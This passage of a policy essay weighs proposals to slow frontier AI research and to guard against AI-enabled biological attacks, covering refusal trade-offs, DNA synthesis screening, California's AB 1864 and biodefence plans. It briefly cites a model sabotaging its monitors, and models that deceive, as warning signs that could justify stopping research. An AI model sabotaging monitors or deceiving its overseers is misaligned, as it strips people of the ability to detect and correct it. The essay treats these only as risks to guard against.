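Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable. He believes AI can be built safely, its benefits are very large, and authoritarian states must not build it first. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible. The promise is important, but nobody outside the company can enforce it, and he does not say what evidence would change his mind.

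On 12 November, Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, as Claims Journal reported in *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' leaders that their technology could threaten humanity.

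Those warnings may be embarrassing in court, but the non-profits are asking for a lot. A judge would have to decide how to treat a disputed future harm under a law about business practices, which models the order should cover, and what evidence would be enough to lift it. The order would also bind only the companies in the case. The lawsuit might still be useful if it forced them to disclose internal evidence about the risks.

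As an alternative to a short wait or a permanent halt, a government could prepare the legal power to stop automated research and use it only if specific evidence appeared, such as rapid acceleration at several companies or a model that sabotaged its monitors. Chan and colleagues stress that governments must prepare before an intelligence explosion, because progress during one would outpace normal policymaking. This approach depends on the warning signs being visible in time.

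### Whether rivals would slow down too

The most common objection to all the stronger measures is that careful companies and countries would slow down while others overtook them. Open Magazine's *AI's Brake War* reports Trump's warning that tighter safety rules could give China an advantage.

The objection has some force if only one company waits. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. If a leading company waited 60 days before using each new model in its research, and rivals kept to their old pace, two generations could use up a four-month lead. This calculation overstates the loss, because the company could still use its older models. Rivals that learn from the leader's products might also slow down when the leader does.

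A law would largely solve the problem among American companies, since all of them would have to wait. It would also avoid the antitrust difficulty, because the companies would not need a private agreement. The law would not bind China, so how long the United States could safely wait would depend on the size of its lead and on any international agreement.

Häggström rejects the objection even for a single company. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever its rivals do. That follows if the danger is as great as he believes. Conitzer's game shows that slowing down alone is a much harder choice for someone who thinks the risk is moderate and that a less careful rival would take the lead.

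### Who would benefit from the rules

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Large companies can afford lawyers, auditors and long delays that a start-up may not be able to. If large companies help write a rule that only they can satisfy, it may do more to protect their profits than the public.

Lehane replies that the rules should exempt start-ups and researchers far from the frontier. He also argues that public rules would reduce the companies' power, because they now largely set their own rules. The exemption is a reasonable answer as long as the thresholds stay high, but if AI gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will eventually cover much smaller companies.

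The charge of self-interest is more convincing for some measures than for others. An approval system or an exemption from antitrust law could easily favour the established companies. But a waiting period mainly restricts whoever has the most capable model and gives competitors time to catch up, so a leader that only wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to propose one.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf agrees with Amodei that competition makes the risks worse, but argues that the industry cannot be left to regulate itself. He notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's public sale of shares. This is a reason for legislators to write the rules.

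### Abuse of the power to stop research

A government that can stop AI research could use this power against its opponents. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed law might let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. This is plausible in the United States, where Amodei is, in Basu's description, a "bogeyman" for Trump's supporters. A president could cite safety to block a critic's model while approving one made by a friend.

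In June, Amodei proposed limiting the government's role to a few serious risks and including protection against favouritism. Uniform rules also help, because officials have less room for favouritism when every company must wait the same number of days. His November plan weakens this advantage by letting an agency extend the wait substantially. The law could require the agency to publish its reasons and apply any extension to all similar models, and could give companies a right to challenge its decisions in court.

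Giving officials the legal authority to intervene would also give them a new way to interfere. Legislators have to weigh that risk against the risk that unchecked self-improvement could concentrate power, which would leave a danger of abuse even if the law withheld that authority.

### The cost of delay

Slower AI progress would postpone benefits as well as risks. Amodei supports slowing down but feels this drawback personally, because his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. He expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a one-year delay could lead to many preventable deaths.

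How much harm a delay would do depends on what the law stops. Amodei's waiting period would put limits on using a new model to build more capable AI. Doctors and scientists could still use the model to look for treatments, so the waiting period would postpone only the discoveries that need a later generation of AI. A complete halt would postpone those discoveries indefinitely, so its supporters need to show that the danger is much greater or that no shorter delay would be enough.

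Amodei now thinks slowing down is worthwhile, but he believes it made little sense in 2023, because models could not yet act or deceive in the ways that now worry researchers, and there was little for safety researchers to study. Researchers have far more to study in today's models, so the case for a delay is stronger. It still depends on companies using the time for safety work that they would not otherwise finish before the next model arrives.

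## Measures proposed against AI-enabled biological attack

Slowing AI research would delay new biological capabilities in AI models, but it would not remove those that released models already have. Proposals to prevent or limit a biological attack therefore involve makers of custom DNA, hospitals and public health agencies as well as AI companies.

### Why the proposals come in layers

RAND published a plan with nine measures in August 2026. According to Axios, the measures are meant to manage access to dangerous information, disrupt access to weapon materials, detect signs of misuse, and deter people from attempting an attack. Guerra, the plan's lead author, calls for a "layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches", in which each barrier catches some of what the others miss.

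If three barriers each stop 70 per cent of attempts and fail independently, only 2.7 per cent of attempts get past all three (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if a tenth of attackers are skilled enough to get past every barrier, at least a tenth of attempts will get through, however well the barriers work against everyone else. Multiple barriers therefore help most when each takes a different ability to get past. For example, someone who can talk a chatbot into helping may still be unable to buy the materials or do the laboratory work.

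RAND's measures cover attackers ranging from lone individuals to people backed by a state, and the four aims are unlikely to work equally well against all of them.

| Aim | Against a lone attacker | Against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Manage information | Useful, because the attacker probably relies on public AI models and data | Weak, because a state has its own experts and can run its own AI |
| Disrupt access to materials | Useful, because the attacker has to buy from commercial suppliers | Weak, because a state can make much of what it needs |
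| Detect misuse | Useful if the attacker leaves traces with companies | Limited, because the work can take place in secret laboratories |
| Deter attacks | Uncertain, because the attacker may not care about the consequences | Useful, because a state has a lot to lose and usually wants some advantage |

A terrorist group with money and a few trained members would fall in between. Protection against disease, such as vaccines and masks, is the only kind of defence that works much the same way whoever the attacker is.

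*Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) ranks a wider set of proposals by feasibility and impact. It selects twelve measures, five of which remove dangerous knowledge from AI models. The rest include filters for biological design models, rewards for people who report safety flaws, better enforcement of existing controls on materials and equipment, and disease surveillance.

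### Safeguards on AI models

A developer can start by leaving dangerous material out of the training data. A model that has never learned something cannot easily explain it, whoever asks. But much of this material also helps people study diseases and make vaccines, so a model trained without it may be less useful to medicine.

Some developers have done little of this so far. Reflection AI, which released its first open-weight model, Beam, in November 2026, filtered personal information and sexual or otherwise unsuitable content out of its training data. The company's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that filters tailored to individual harms will come in future training.

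Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. This is difficult because a model that learns to refuse more often may also refuse harmless questions. In one stage of Reflection's safety training, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3 per cent, but answers to harmless ones fell by 10.5 per cent. In the next stage, refusals of harmful requests fell by 4.4 per cent and answers to harmless ones rose by 9.9 per cent.

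Reflection then tested Beam and 12 other open-weight models on 398 high-risk biology requests and 144 harmless ones. Beam refused 64.6 per cent of the high-risk requests, the second-best result, and answered 97.2 per cent of the harmless ones. Ten of the 13 models refused fewer than 36 per cent of the high-risk requests. The test counted any substantive reply as an answer, even a wrong one, so these figures measure willingness to help more than actual help. They also come from single questions, whereas a determined user would keep trying after a refusal.

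Separate filters, like those Anthropic uses, check questions and answers for dangerous content. They cost money to run, but the bigger drawback may be that they block scientists' harmless questions. Suppose attackers ask ten of every million biology questions, and a filter blocks nine of those ten and 1 per cent of the rest. It would block about 10,000 harmless questions along with the nine dangerous ones.

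Vetted access is meant to reduce the burden that safety restrictions place on legitimate research. The public gets a more restricted version of a model, while scientists who prove who they are and where they work can use the full version. Axios reports that Anthropic withholds protein design and some other research abilities from general users of its most capable model, although one of its models had just designed proteins that could help with the search for new drugs. OpenAI offers its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to selected institutions and can narrow or withdraw their access.

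Vetting probably works best for researchers at well-known universities. Those at small companies, or in countries that AI companies distrust, may find it much harder to qualify. Vetting also can't show what a scientist intends, and the users in Anthropic's five cases of suspected misuse were working scientists.

### Design models and biological data

Safeguards on chatbots do not cover all the AI that matters in biology. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026), who uses AI in bioengineering, argues that the most important tools for biological design are not chatbots. Kaelber therefore doubts that stronger safeguards on leading models, or slower development, would hold off biological threats as well as they might cyberattacks.

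RAND wants to protect the specialised models and their training data. Drug companies already keep much of their data private, so Guerra worries more about open tools and data from universities and research institutes. Guerra proposes large public projects to produce data for curing diseases, with tiers of access so that only legitimate scientists can use the data most helpful to an attacker.

Biologists have good reasons to be wary of restricting access to biological data. Open data lets anyone check a result or build on it, as Google DeepMind did with AlphaFold 2. The harm to science depends largely on how much data is restricted. If it is a small share, most researchers may hardly notice. Restrictions work much better on new data than on data that people have already copied.

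### Why open-weight models weaken this layer

Filters and vetted access do not protect an open-weight model that people run themselves. The only remaining safeguards are those the developer built into the model by leaving hazardous information out of its training data and training it to refuse harmful requests.

Reflection argues that open-weight models also improve safety, because independent researchers can inspect them, stress-test them and find their faults. That is a real benefit, and open models also let people work with private data on their own computers. But a researcher who finds a dangerous fault in a released model can only help to fix the next version.

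Developers of open-weight models therefore have to judge the danger before release. Reflection judges it by marginal risk, which is how much a new model adds to the danger from what people can already get. It rated Beam "Limited" for biological weapons, a rating it gives to models that do not materially change the balance between attack and defence or add to the threat from comparable open models.

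The test scores give this argument some support. On questions about practical laboratory work with human pathogens, Beam scored 61 per cent, the highest of the 13 models, but four others were within a percentage point. All 13 scored at least 48 per cent, while a score of 31 per cent beats the median expert answering questions in their own speciality. Beam came eighth on a broader test of molecular biology. It therefore probably adds little to what other open models can already explain. However, anyone can now download a model that answers questions about laboratory work with pathogens better than most experts, though a good answer does not guarantee success in a laboratory.

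If developers across the industry judge each model only by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what is already available, small increases can add up to a large one, because every release raises the baseline for the next. If each of ten releases made an attacker 10 per cent more likely to succeed than the one before, no single release would look important, but together they would make success about 2.6 times as likely. Developers could guard against this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI.

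### Reflection's trial with 20 people

Reflection also tested whether Beam would help a novice more than Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was already available. It recruited 20 people who had not studied science or technology and had at most an undergraduate education. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. They had five hours to write a laboratory plan involving a dangerous virus, with no other help. A specialist scored the plans against 14 criteria, but nobody carried them out.

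| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
| Participants who scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Average score | 0.4 | 6.6 |

One person, who scored 56 points with Kimi K3, accounts for almost all of the gap between the averages. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would be about 1.1. Reflection saw a slight safety advantage for Beam, but concluded only that neither model gives novices material help towards a biological weapon.

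Even that conclusion is too strong, because the trial had no group that used only the internet. The trial was also very small. When one person in ten scores above zero, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant, that the trial covered only one virus, and that a written plan does not test laboratory skill or access to materials.

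The trial is suited to the narrower question of whether Beam is more dangerous than a model people already have. It found no sign that Beam is, but almost everyone scored zero, so it could have detected only a very large difference. It also doesn't show how much Beam would help trained scientists, who could make much better use of its knowledge. Reflection treats the trial as one piece of evidence among several and has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

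### How gene synthesis screening works

An attacker also needs materials, however good the advice. Kaelber argues that AI will not let people make viruses unless they can get essential supplies, which gives suppliers a chance to stop them. Many biologists order custom DNA online, and the companies that make it can check the orders.

In gene synthesis screening, the company making the DNA compares each order with sequences that experts consider dangerous. It also checks that the customer is a real person or institution with a legitimate use for the order. If something looks wrong, the company can ask questions or refuse to ship. It keeps records so that investigators can trace the source of a threat that the screening missed. Manufacturers of benchtop machines, which let laboratories make their own DNA, can also check who is buying one and build screening into the machine.

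Companies in the industry formed a consortium for voluntary safeguards in 2009, and Quartz (2026) reports that many large suppliers already screen their orders. But a company that screens has to pay for staff and software, and may lose impatient customers to one that doesn't. A legal requirement to screen would remove that disadvantage.

On 4 June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for DNA synthesis. The letter, published as FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), calls the evidence on AI's effect on present threats "genuinely mixed". The signatories argue that screening makes sense whatever one's view of AI, because scientists and governments recognised the weakness in the DNA supply decades ago.

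Few other proposals about AI have support from people who disagree so much about the danger. The signatories include Kapoor, who considers AI a normal technology, and Endy, who judged that chatbots currently have a modest effect on biosecurity. Executives at Twist Bioscience and Ansa Biotechnologies, which would have to obey the rules, also signed.

The American government has a newer DNA screening policy for science it funds. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, Congress would have to act to cover other buyers. This is a serious gap because a terrorist is unlikely to have federal research funding.

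*Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, from the American think tank CSIS, warns that screening against fixed lists of dangerous sequences will not be enough if people can easily design new organisms. CSIS considers that capability well beyond current AI but possibly closer than it seems. One response is to judge a sequence by what it is likely to do as well as by its resemblance to listed sequences. That requires better science and regular updates, so CSIS wants Congress to fund work on standards.

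### California's AB 1864

California acted before Congress did. Lehane endorsed the state's bill AB 1864 on OpenAI's behalf as "an important physical safeguard". The bill passed its final vote in the state Assembly by 77 to 0, and the governor signed it on 30 September 2026.

The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), covers companies that make custom DNA or benchtop DNA machines in California or sell them to customers there. They must follow the September 2024 federal screening framework and publicly declare that they do. California treats each "should" in the framework as an obligation. Parts of the framework due to take effect on or after 13 October 2026 will not apply under the state law until a year later.

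A company that breaks the law can be penalized up to $5,000 a day, depending on how serious the violation is. The maximum is about $1.8 million a year, which could ruin a small supplier but might not worry a large one. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case. The act does not itself require an outside audit, so the Attorney General may have trouble verifying a company's declaration.

AB 1864 also writes the 2024 version of the framework into state law, so a future president cannot weaken California's rules by rewriting the federal document. However, improvements to that document will not apply unless the state legislature adopts them, which could become a problem if AI changes what companies need to look for.

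A state law can cover only part of the market. In The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a signatory of the June letter credits California but argues for one federal standard with audits and real penalties. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that if companies must screen before they can sell in the United States, foreign suppliers may screen too in order to keep their American customers. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on their own measures. Hopkins also warns of gridlock in Congress and of companies shaping the rules to suit themselves.

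### Why attack may outpace defence

If prevention fails, defenders have to catch up with a disease that is already spreading. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a blog post about RAND research, argues that biology currently favours the attacker, because a single pathogen that gets past defences could cause a global catastrophe. Defenders have more money, better laboratories and open access to science, but these advantages could shrink as biotechnology becomes cheaper and AI makes it easier to use.

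The attacker also has an advantage in speed, because a virus spreads by itself while people have to make and deliver a vaccine. AI may greatly shorten vaccine design but do little to speed up testing, manufacturing or delivery.

The table shows roughly how much the delay matters. It starts with ten infected people and gives the total if infections keep doubling at a steady rate.

| Time for infections to double | After 60 days | After 100 days |
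|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 41,000 | 10 million |
| 10 days | 640 | 10,000 |
| 20 days | 80 | 320 |

Real outbreaks do not grow this regularly, because people become immune or change their behaviour. But in the fastest case, where infections double every five days, noticing the disease and starting work on a vaccine 15 days sooner would leave only an eighth as many people infected when the vaccine was ready. Masks and clean air could prevent even more infections. If they lengthened the doubling time to ten days, there would be about a thousandth as many infections after 100 days.

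Measures that slow transmission can also be prepared before anyone knows which disease is coming. A vaccine usually has to match a particular virus or family of viruses, whereas a good mask works against many airborne diseases. This makes protective equipment especially valuable against a new virus.

### OpenAI's biodefence plan

OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026) is a plan with five parts: access to advanced AI for trusted defenders, faster work on vaccines and treatments, early warning, better diagnosis and response, and measurement of both the risks and the benefits. OpenAI wants defenders to have strong biological AI before less responsible people can use similar abilities to do harm.

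AI could provide early warning by looking for unusual patterns in genetic, medical, agricultural and environmental data. It could also help governments rehearse their response and decide where to send supplies. The plan includes better respiratory protection, cleaner indoor air, and improvements to DNA screening and supply chains. OpenAI forbids users of the programme to do research that makes pathogens more harmful.

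OpenAI concedes that "Biology is physical", so progress also depends on laboratories, factories, hospitals and public trust. This is a sensible limit on what an AI company can promise. OpenAI wants the work judged by its results, such as earlier warnings and faster responses, but so far the plan is mostly a list of intentions, with no budget, deadlines or numerical targets. Governments would have to pay for much of what it describes.

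Many of the same measures would help against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents. Kaelber thinks the most important defence against biological risk from AI is the ability to counter pandemics of known viruses. Spending on this would be worthwhile even if AI turned out to help attackers very little, while spending on chatbot filters would then be much harder to justify.

### Deterrence by resilience

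Preparing for an outbreak might also discourage an attack. Governments traditionally deter enemies by threatening punishment or making an attack too difficult to carry out. *Deterrence by Resilience*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in August 2026, considers both methods increasingly inadequate as more people gain access to powerful biology. It proposes reducing an enemy's confidence that an attack would succeed, spread or bring a strategic advantage. RAND also treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence.

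Deterrence through resilience makes most sense against a state or an organised group with a political aim. A government that expects its target to detect and contain an outbreak within days has less reason to risk war. Someone who wants only to cause deaths might be satisfied with a much smaller outbreak. Resilience would still save lives in that case, even if it failed to deter the attack.

Deterrence also depends on identifying the attacker, since a state that expects to remain anonymous has less to fear. The Belfer Center recommends that the United States develop a permanent ability to tell whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and where it came from. That would include tools for recognising organisms that AI helped to design.

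Other, more practical recommendations address the slow stages of defence, which AI alone can't speed up. The Belfer Center calls for a national system to monitor wastewater for signs of disease, and a fund that releases money automatically in an emergency. Large hospitals would keep clinical trials ready to start, with contracts already in place. Private laboratories and factories would form a reserve, much as American airlines lend aircraft to the military in a crisis.

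They would also be expensive, and governments find it hard to keep paying for equipment they hope never to use. The Belfer Center accepts that its proposed rules for AI models, DNA orders and laboratories would impose costs on companies, and suggests tax credits and some protection from liability for those that adopt strong safeguards. Such protection would need limits, because a company that can't be sued has less reason to be careful.

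The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) shares many of these priorities. In July it added AI to the Commission's list of technologies that the United States should develop for biodefence and called for investment in surveillance, medical countermeasures, ways to trace an attack, and safeguards on AI models.

### Mistakes that could let an attack through

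*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior American officials. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic, while several states and other groups raced to acquire similar weapons. The exercises exposed gaps in what the government could do and problems in how its institutions work. Like NTI's exercise in Munich, they tested the response to such a virus, not how likely it is.

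A pre-mortem starts from an imagined disaster and works backwards to the decisions that made it possible. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, applies this method to cyber and chemical attacks as well as biological ones. It considers how mistakes by AI developers, model distributors and governments could each contribute to an attack, and makes nine predictions that later events could prove wrong.

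Present arrangements leave room for mistakes by developers, distributors and governments. A developer might release an open-weight model after a trial too small to detect a serious danger. A distributor might keep offering a model without checking who uses it, or let a banned customer return. A government might require screening for the scientists it funds but not for other buyers. Any one of these mistakes might do no harm if the other safeguards worked, which could make it easy for the people responsible to leave it uncorrected.
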